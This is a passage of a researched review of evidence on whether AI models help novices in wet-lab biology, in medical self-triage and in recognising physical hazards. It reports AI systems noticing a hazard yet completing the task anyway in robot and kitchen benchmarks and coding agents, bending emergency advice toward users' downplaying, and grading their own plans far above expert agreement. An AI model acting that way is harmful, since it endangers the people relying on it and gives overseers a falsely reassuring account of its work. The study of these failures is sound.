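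The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to join pieces of DNA correctly, and to get cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The fifth was to measure how much genetic material was in a sample. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

The scorers did not know which samples came from the AI arm. Participants had code names, and two couriers who did no scoring collected the samples and mixed those from both arms together. The researchers registered the trial before it began and registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which arm. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, because failing any one would stop someone trying to make a virus.

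### Few people finished, with or without AI

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
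| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. One or two lucky participants could have reversed that order.

The clearest gain was in growing cells. A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, gave p = 0.059, and the usual two-sided test would roughly double that. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, the gap was larger. In that subset, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group, and the difference was statistically significant on the one-sided test (p = 0.025). But participants chose whether to keep coming, so this comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

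Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered.

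The researchers had designed the trial to detect a much larger effect. They assumed that 19% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, and that about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a benefit that would matter to a biosecurity official. Serious accidents would presumably have been rarer than completed viruses, and so even harder to compare between arms.

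Most experts had also expected more beginners to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The best predictions, 8% and 16%, came from "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate forecasts but no special knowledge of viruses. The virologists may have forgotten how much of their skill beginners lack, which would fit the idea of tacit knowledge, but a group of 17 is too small to rule out chance.

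### Getting further with AI

To measure partial progress, the researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached each step except the final one of the DNA task. (The trial's shorter summary reports this pattern for 16 of 17 steps.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier one. In a model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

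More participants in the AI arm also started each task, which gave that arm more chances for an accident, as an early start did for Team Claude and its robot dog. But among participants who succeeded, those with AI needed fewer attempts, with a median of three instead of four for growing cells and five instead of eight for measuring small volumes. Since each attempt risks a spill, it is unclear which arm had more chances for an accident overall.

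### No published count of accidents

The paper does not report how many accidents, spills or breaches of the safety rules happened in either arm, so readers cannot tell whether there were none or the researchers left them out. All the main, secondary and exploratory outcomes that it describes as planned in advance measure task success or the time people took to succeed. The paper states that the trial satisfies CONSORT 2025, a reporting standard for randomised trials under which researchers should report the harms in each arm.

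The trial would have been an unusually good place to count safety lapses. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, trained safety officers supervised participants throughout. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of nearly 23,000 hours of laboratory work. Minor lapses, such as reaching for the wrong bottle, could have been common enough to compare.

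Such a count would have been harder to keep fair than the scores. A courier can hide where a sample came from, but an officer could tell which arm a person was in from the room they worked in or from a chatbot on their screen.

It would also have been weaker evidence about people working at home, because both arms had the safety training and somebody nearby to stop them. The training would have made up for some of any failure by AI models to mention precautions, and made any reminders they did give less useful, so the arms would have behaved more alike than two groups of untrained people.

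The researchers kept logs of the AI arm's conversations, which might still contain some evidence on hazard awareness. Members of that arm sent an average of 23 messages a day. The logs could show how often beginners asked about danger and how often a model warned them without being asked, but the researchers analysed them for other purposes.

Growing cells is the measured outcome closest to careful handling, because it depends partly on sterile technique, the habits that keep stray microbes out of the cells. Biologists usually learn these habits from a mentor. The AI arm did somewhat better at growing cells, which is mildly encouraging, although a person can keep a sample clean without protecting themselves from it.

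### The wrong materials

The DNA task produced the closest thing to a silent error. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and request them before doing any work by hand. The AI arm made its first requests sooner than the internet arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

The wrong DNA looks the same in a tube as the right DNA, so a participant could carry out each later step perfectly, get a failed result and reasonably blame their technique. The mistake is hard to notice, like a wrong setting on a real dial, whereas a person looking for the red button would find that it did not exist.

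The mistake was also hard for the researchers to see. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, reviewed the AI arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original scoring had counted 56 people in that arm as requesting the correct materials. Many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones.

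| AI arm, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Counted at first as requesting the correct ones | 56 |
| Used the correct ones in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the first count, 12 of the 56 people with the correct materials succeeded (21%), so most seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill. The second count included only the 29 people whose choices could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded (41%). Much of the apparent lack of skill was therefore due to wrong decisions in planning. The 41% may overestimate beginners' manual skill, since the people who chose wrongly might also have done worse at the bench. The recount covers only the AI arm, so it does not show whether people without AI chose better or worse.

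The trial's researchers suggest that beginners may lack the background to notice when a model's answer is wrong or incomplete, or to know what to ask next. An expert can do both. In this laboratory, choosing the wrong material wasted a few days' work. But someone who cannot tell that a recommended material is wrong would also struggle to recognize that it is hazardous, or that the instructions leave out a precaution.

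Finding such errors afterwards takes a lot of work. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, wrote a piece on its lessons for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He lists searching hundreds of pages of conversation for a model's wrong advice as one of the challenges for later trials.

### Less trust in AI, and a preference for video

Between weeks two and eight, participants in the AI arm became less confident that AI was helping them, while those in the internet arm became more confident that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the decline in the AI arm to the models' shortcomings rather than the difficulty of the work.

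This differs from the security trials, in which programmers usually thought their code was safer than it was. Feedback is a likely reason. An insecure login page keeps working, but a beginner in the laboratory soon learns that the cells have died or that the DNA is wrong, and eight weeks of such results could reduce their trust in a chatbot. Most hazards don't give that kind of feedback. Someone who skips a precaution and comes to no harm has no reason to trust the advice less, so beginners may come to trust a model's instructions less without becoming more cautious about what it leaves out.

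When asked at the end which resources had helped most, participants in both arms named YouTube more often than any single AI model, even though those in the AI arm had spent more time with AI than with any one website. The comparison slightly favors YouTube, because people who valued chatbots could split their answers among three companies' models, while people who valued videos nearly all meant YouTube.

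The researchers think that demonstrations convey some things better than text, such as how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. These belong to Rasmussen's skill level. A beginner watching a video on how to transfer cells may also notice that the person on screen is wearing gloves and working inside a cabinet, while a chatbot asked the same question might give only the steps. The trial didn't test whether participants picked up precautions this way, and many videos leave them out.

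AI's benefit was clearest in growing cells, but if text cannot convey such skills, AI should have helped least there. The internet arm also did well at this task, with a 55% success rate. The paper calls that rate much higher than anticipated, although the sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. Perhaps participants learned the movements from videos and used AI for the plan, but the trial did not separate the effects of the two.

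### Much larger gains on paper

AI helps novices far more with written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer computing tasks, each either with or without AI.

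Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had results from experts, who could use the internet but not AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their results don't show the best they could do. The typical gain from AI may be smaller than 4.16 times, since the paper describes a roughly fourfold improvement on one test as its most extreme case.

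The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. The novices missed some correct information because they asked poor questions or overruled the model when it was right. A novice could miss a safety warning in the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gain in its study of written plans for an experiment, published in December 2025. People with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds exaggerate the difference when the outcome is fairly common. If 20% of people without AI wrote a workable plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times the share.

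| Task | Gain with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answering biology problems | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Writing a workable plan | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| A typical laboratory task | 1.4 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap between paper and bench is wide enough to need explaining.

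### Why the bench is different

One reason may be that novices in the laboratory have to work out what to ask. In most tests, experts write the questions in technical terms that an AI model handles well, and a novice can pass them on to the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written requests.

According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Earlier tests may have left much of this out because they relied on charts and pictures that scientists had selected for publication. OpenAI built 100 tasks from raw experimental data to fill the gap.

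Laboratory work also consists of many steps, any of which can spoil the result. This could even increase AI's benefit. If a procedure has ten steps and AI raises the chance of getting each one right from 80% to 85%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 20%. But the gain depends on AI helping at the hardest step too. In the trial, only about one in six people completed the DNA task, and AI did not improve performance on it. The main outcome required completing all three core tasks, so getting better at growing cells could raise it only slightly.

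The gap also appears among professional researchers. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that they use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Experts can spot a wrong reagent and ask a good question, so some of their difficulty must have another cause, perhaps the time that physical work takes.

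Participants may also have used AI badly. Two in five people in the AI arm never uploaded a picture, though they could have photographed their cells and asked the AI whether the cells looked healthy. Heavier users did not clearly do better at growing cells. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is consistent with effects ranging from moderate harm to a large benefit.

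The UK AI Security Institute reported the opposite pattern from its own laboratory studies, in which novices succeeded at hard tasks with AI and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It has published no figures for these studies. The trial's interval is wide, so the two findings may not conflict. Neither shows that more use causes more success, because people may consult a chatbot more often when they are diligent or when they are stuck.

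In his METR post, Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. The trial's estimate could be too low because participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and other companies may later build tools that make the models more useful. But it could also be too high, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A person starting from nothing would have to do much more, without safety officers.

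### Waiting for a trial with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a physical trial of this kind with 2026 models, though Active Site has said it will repeat and refine the method. The main obstacle is time. Righetti puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, about the same as a good set of written test questions, but it took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. He suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests.

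Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger benefit, since the models' advice has improved. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more cautious after learning the first trial's result. Their median prediction was that 7% of participants given AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They had been far too optimistic about AI the first time and may have overcorrected.

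## Members of the public judging medical danger with a chatbot

Studies of medical self-assessment test whether people can recognise a danger when they meet one, which neither the robot experiment nor the laboratory trial did. A person with a bad headache has to decide whether to lie down, see a doctor or call an ambulance, and the right choice depends on noticing signs of something serious. Participants in these studies don't operate machines, but most are novices at medicine. Doctors agree on the answers in advance, so researchers can score participants' hazard awareness directly. Participants also judge similar numbers of cases with and without AI, so neither group has more chances to make a mistake.

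### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in a written scenario. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. Without seeing those answers, four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms and the "red flag" conditions that would be most serious.

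The researchers registered the design in advance and randomly assigned participants to four arms. Participants in three arms were given a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Those in the control arm could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each arm, at most two per person.

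Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions behind their choice, and this answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. The researchers later gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right urgency |
|---|---|---|
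| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control arm | about 47% | about 43% |

The control arm's figures are estimates. The control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, that implies about 47% for the control arm. On urgency, no arm differed significantly from the control arm, and the average across all four arms was 43%.

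People with a chatbot were therefore worse at naming what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do about it. People in the control group also named red-flag conditions more often, by a factor of 1.57 (1.28 to 1.92). This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can leave novices less aware of a hazard than they would have been without it. The intervals are probably a little too narrow because they treat two answers from one person as independent, but the gap is large enough that it would remain after correcting for this.

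The chatbots faced a demanding comparison, since the health service writes its website to tell the public when to seek help. Better communication between participants and chatbots could also have improved the urgency scores only modestly, because the average would have risen from 43% to about 56% if everyone had copied the model's choice. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious their condition was.

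### Where the warning got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Only about a third of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. Some information did not get through when participants described the scenario to the model, and more was lost between the model's replies and the participants' answers.

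Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot could usefully reply.

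Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, in a scenario based on bleeding around the brain. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. If that detail made the difference, a person had to know that suddenness mattered to get the warning, whereas a doctor would have asked about it.

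The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion at first, then added wrong ones when the person gave more detail. Another recommended calling part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Participants had trouble picking out the correct part of the chatbots' advice. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some participants corrected a chatbot, though. One steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it had misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain usually caused by a kidney stone.

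Unlike the programmers in the Stanford security trial, chatbot users were no more confident than the control arm, and Command R+ users were less confident. People in every arm tended to be more confident when they were right. But GPT-4o users were more willing than the control arm to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though the chatbot had not improved their answers.

The researchers then replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, which named a relevant condition in 61% of cases and chose the right urgency in 57%. Their scores were poor predictors of which scenarios real people found hard, and the scores for naming conditions did not predict this at all. This is a reason for caution about the Los Alamos researchers' proposal to follow a large human experiment with simulated tests of each new model, at least if those tests simulate the novice too.

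The participants were paid £2.25 to read about an illness and were neither in pain nor frightened. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully because they can feel them, or less fully because they are panicking.

### Three months of sodium bromide

A real patient's case shows what can happen when a chatbot lacks context about why someone is asking. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

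Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. Within a day of admission, he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. He spent three weeks in hospital, gradually recovering with fluids and other treatment.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what he asked, whether he said he planned to eat the substitute, or whether the reply included a warning. They judged from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted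 to know.

Their test makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him. If his conversation went the same way, the reply might have been correct for cleaning but dangerous if applied to cooking. He had studied nutrition at college, so he was able to design an experiment on himself, but he apparently didn't know to ask whether bromide was safe to eat.

Nothing obvious alerted him to the error when he changed salts, and the later signs, such as acne, tiredness, poor sleep and thirst, have many causes that are more common than bromide. The hospital's routine blood test registered bromide as chloride, so his chloride level appeared too high even though he had cut chloride from his diet. The doctors found the cause with the help of poison specialists and later confirmed it with a test for bromide.

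Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to terms of service under which ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man may not have thought that rule covered a question about replacing salt.

One case cannot show how often this happens. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many people asked a chatbot about replacing salt, and nobody has published that number. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, but nearly all of them must be asking about something else. The number of poisonings is also uncertain, since someone with milder symptoms might never have been diagnosed. A person whom ChatGPT warned against taking bromide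 would leave no hospital record. The case also does not show that AI made such poisonings more common, because people have developed bromism from supplements and sedatives without using a chatbot.

In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, 285 of 2,460 survey respondents (11.6%) said they had put off or cancelled medical care because of AI advice. The figure does not separate people who needed the care from those who did not.

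### A symptom checker that improved judgement

In one trial, AI did improve lay people's judgement, mainly by correctly telling them when they could stay at home. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany one of 27 descriptions of symptoms written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and chose again.

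Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%). The following counts are calculated from the percentages reported for each level of urgency.

| Right answer | Correct before Ada | Correct after Ada | Correct before ChatGPT | Correct after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| See a doctor | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
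| Treat it yourself | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All cases | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 |

Of the 34 extra correct answers with Ada, 29 came from cases that people could treat themselves. ChatGPT made people more cautious. Five more people recognised an emergency, but ten fewer recognised a harmless problem, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the total. At recognising emergencies alone, ChatGPT did about as well as Ada. Only 22 people per group judged an emergency, and neither improvement was statistically significant. Some of the improvement may also have come from simply thinking again, since no group reconsidered without advice.

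Most people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer: 21 of 29 with Ada and 22 of 36 with ChatGPT. In separate interviews, some people who found the advice contradictory or overwhelming decided to see a doctor quickly. Confusion is less dangerous when there is an obvious safe choice, and a beginner in a laboratory may not have one.

The research team had entered the symptoms, so participants could not leave anything out, and the trial tested only whether they could use the advice. Ada might have helped less if participants had described the symptoms themselves. Ada was also one of the best apps available. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom apps judged urgency correctly in 11.5% to 90% of cases, compared with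 57.8% to 76% for chatbot models and 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people.

There is also some evidence from actual patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at the care people received as well as the care they intended to seek. The study found that a symptom-assessment platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services.

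### Newer chatbots

The published trials of lay people's judgement still appear to use models from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have mostly tested newer systems without patients. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' medical questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases with small variations. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

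That 52% rate comes from only two medical problems, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in another 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. With the asthma attack, it identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. This resembles the coding agents that identified a security risk and left it in place.

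A user's misjudgement can also affect the advice. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of responses when a remark from family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use, because people are meant to ask ChatGPT Health follow-up questions and give it more context (Advisory Board, 2026). The objection is partly fair, since the researchers made the system choose one of four levels of urgency. But in the Oxford trial, where people could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked, many never supplied the facts they had left out.

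A chatbot could ask users for information they leave out. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice to patients, treats asking for missing information and giving brief precautions as the right first step in some cases. It also identifies mixed signals as a problem, where a reply contains relevant medical facts but leaves unclear what the person should do now.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that asks about a person's situation before answering. Participants in a randomised, blinded comparison rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings are weak evidence that it improved people's judgement, because GPT-4o's users in the Oxford trial also viewed chatbots favourably.

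*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began recruiting in July 2026, should provide a better test. It will compare two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot among 220 people. One version asks about the patient's history, then lists, in a fixed format, possible conditions, their likelihood and how urgently to seek care. This design targets both losses in the Oxford trial. But both groups will have a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either version beats a web search. It is due to finish in July 2027.

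A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared more recent chatbots with web search. It enrolled 6,360 people, who judged a written case before and after using either a search engine or one of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 or R1. The university completed the trial in July 2025 but does not appear to have published the results.

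The study's exclusion rules could favour the chatbot. The researchers exclude people in the chatbot group who finished in under six minutes, but exclude people in the search group only if they finished in under three. If quick answers tend to be careless, this removes more careless people from the chatbot group. The researchers also exclude people in both groups who answered "don't know", although not knowing is one of the outcomes a trial of hazard awareness should count.

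## How well AI models recognise physical hazards

In the Oxford medical trial, the chatbots could have given users far more information than the users got from them. It is less clear that chatbots have the knowledge to recognise physical hazards, and a chatbot can warn a novice about a phone in a full sink only if it recognises the danger. Recent tests suggest that models often miss physical hazards, and sometimes recognise one but carry on with the task anyway.

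### Laboratory scenes

LabSafety Bench tests how well models identify laboratory hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of unsafe actions, partly through 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, highlights a result from the journal version of the benchmark paper, published in January 2026. Letting a model look up relevant documents before answering, a standard way to keep it accurate, often made its safety answers worse. A novice who gives a chatbot the manual may therefore not get better warnings.

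In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested models on what a laboratory robot would see. They photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and built 164 tasks around the scenes. Some tasks were harmless, some required the robot to stop and alert a person, and some were so dangerous that it should refuse.

The models first answered multiple-choice questions, then had to list what was unsafe in each scene, identify the kind of danger it created and plan what to do. The score for these open answers averages ten measures, such as how far a model's list overlapped with the experts' list and how often the model judged the more dangerous scenes correctly. People with relevant training took the same test.

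| | Multiple choice | Open-answer score | Dangerous scenes rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the best open-answer score, but it had also helped to write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage. Models scored 32 points lower on average with open answers than with multiple choice. The trained people lost fewer than five points, so stricter scoring cannot explain most of the models' drop. Multiple-choice scores were also a poor guide to how well models gave open answers or rated danger. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tied on multiple choice but were almost ten points apart on open answers, and o3, which had the highest multiple-choice score, underrated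 the danger in nearly half of the dangerous scenes.

GPT-5.2 identified 70% of the hazards that experts had marked, but the experts had marked only 42% of the things it flagged. More than half of the warnings a novice received would therefore be about things the experts had not marked, and the novice would have no easy way to tell which to take seriously.

The models did worst at naming the kind of danger a scene created. Sun and colleagues scored this by dividing the number of dangers on both lists by the number on at least one. The trained people scored 87%, while no model in the main results scored above 31%. Models also often overlooked clear glassware, apparently because opaque, high-contrast objects dominated the image, and they missed small hazard symbols in low-resolution pictures. Close-up views from the robot's wrists were more useful than distant ones for judging fine detail, which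 is a reason to doubt warnings based on one photograph of a whole bench.

GPT-4o graded the plans for safety and feasibility and gave its own an average of 78%, but 33% of them matched the experts' plans. Some of the others may also have been safe, since there can be several good ways to do a task. However, the grade and match rate for trained people's plans were only three points apart, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A novice who asks one AI model to check another's plan could easily get approval for a plan that doesn't deserve it.

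A few results cover later models. *LabOPBench* (October 2026) includes 21 questions on experiment safety and reports two scores for each of eight models. GPT-5.5 did best, with 42.9% and 50.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%, although it scored above 85% on questions about experiment notes. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the ranking means little. The low scores across all eight models are more informative. None of these tests covers the stronger models released since.

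### Naming a hazard and dealing with it

AI models are better at spotting a hazard when asked about it than at dealing with it during a task. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in simulated kitchens in *SafetyALFRED*. They added one of six kinds of hazard to a scene, such as a phone in the sink where a robot was about to wash a butter knife. One copy of a model judged whether the scene contained a hazard and said what it was. A second copy had to wash the knife, and passed only if it first chose the action that removed the hazard and gave that as the action's purpose.

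The models worked from pictures, either alone or with an accurate written description of the objects in view. With the description, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 11 models, named 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. From pictures alone, it named 52.5% and dealt with 33.1%. The gap depended heavily on the kind of hazard.

| Hazard (Gemini 2.5 Pro, with description) | Named when asked | Dealt with during the task |
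|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 100% |
| Misuse of an appliance | 100% | 92.9% |
| Food spoilage | 100% | 91.7% |
| Property damage | 85.7% | 35.7% |
| Poor hygiene | 92.9% | 28.6% |
| Falls and trips | 76.5% | 11.8% |

Because of the cost, the researchers tested this model on only 100 examples, and each row appears to be based on 12 to 17 scenes. The smaller models ran on the full set and showed a wider gap between naming hazards and dealing with them. Qwen 3 VL 32B named 57.2% of hazards and dealt with 19.7%.

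That model chose the right next step 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard, so it could plan well enough. Most wrong choices across the models were steps towards finishing the job. The coding agents that noted a security risk and left it in the app behaved similarly.

The test conditions also favoured the models. The instructions included a worked example of removing a different kind of hazard. The researchers also supplied the correct sequence of earlier actions at every step, so an earlier mistake could not keep a model from encountering the hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real homes.

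In another test, the copy acting as judge passed its warnings to the copy doing the task. This raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's success rate from 0.7% to 71.1% for misused appliances but lowered it from 71.2% to 43.7% for fire, and the average over all six hazards rose only to 32.5%. A separate safety check can bring out knowledge the model already has, but even a correct warning often did not lead to the right action.

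### False alarms and requests for help

A model can avoid missing hazards by warning about everything, but that gives people good reason to ignore its warnings. In the simulated kitchens, nearly all the models reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes where the researchers hadn't added one.

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured both missed hazards and false alarms across 23 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as watering a plant beside a power strip or lighting a candle near flour. Fifteen tasks involved a hazard and eight did not, and each model attempted every task 100 times. The published error rates are shares of all runs. The table instead gives missed hazards as a share of the runs with a hazard, and false alarms as a share of the runs without one.

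| Model | Hazards missed | False alarms | No valid first answer (all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 46% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 2% | 0.3% | 31% |
| InternVL 2.5 4B | 0% | 0% | 99% |

InternVL made no errors of either kind because it almost never gave a valid answer, so a ranking by errors alone would put it first. GPT-4o missed fewer hazards than its smaller version but raised three times as many false alarms. These models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The runs still show how a model can go wrong after it has recognised a hazard.

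In one task, the robot had to cut fruit with a person nearby. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL 72B identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs, but never asked for help and cut the fruit anyway. Every run ended in an unsafe state. In 52 of 100 runs of the watering task under one setup, GPT-4o mini planned to move the power strip first but left out the step of picking it up. All 52 ended in an unsafe state, and in 32 of them the robot still watered the plant.

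Making the task easier could make the outcome less safe. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robot a simpler way to grip the watering can, GPT-4o mini's success at watering the plant rose from 64% to 100%, but its rate of watering the plant safely fell from 36% to zero. GPT-4o improved on both measures. Someone who checked only whether the plant got watered would have missed GPT-4o mini's drop in safety.

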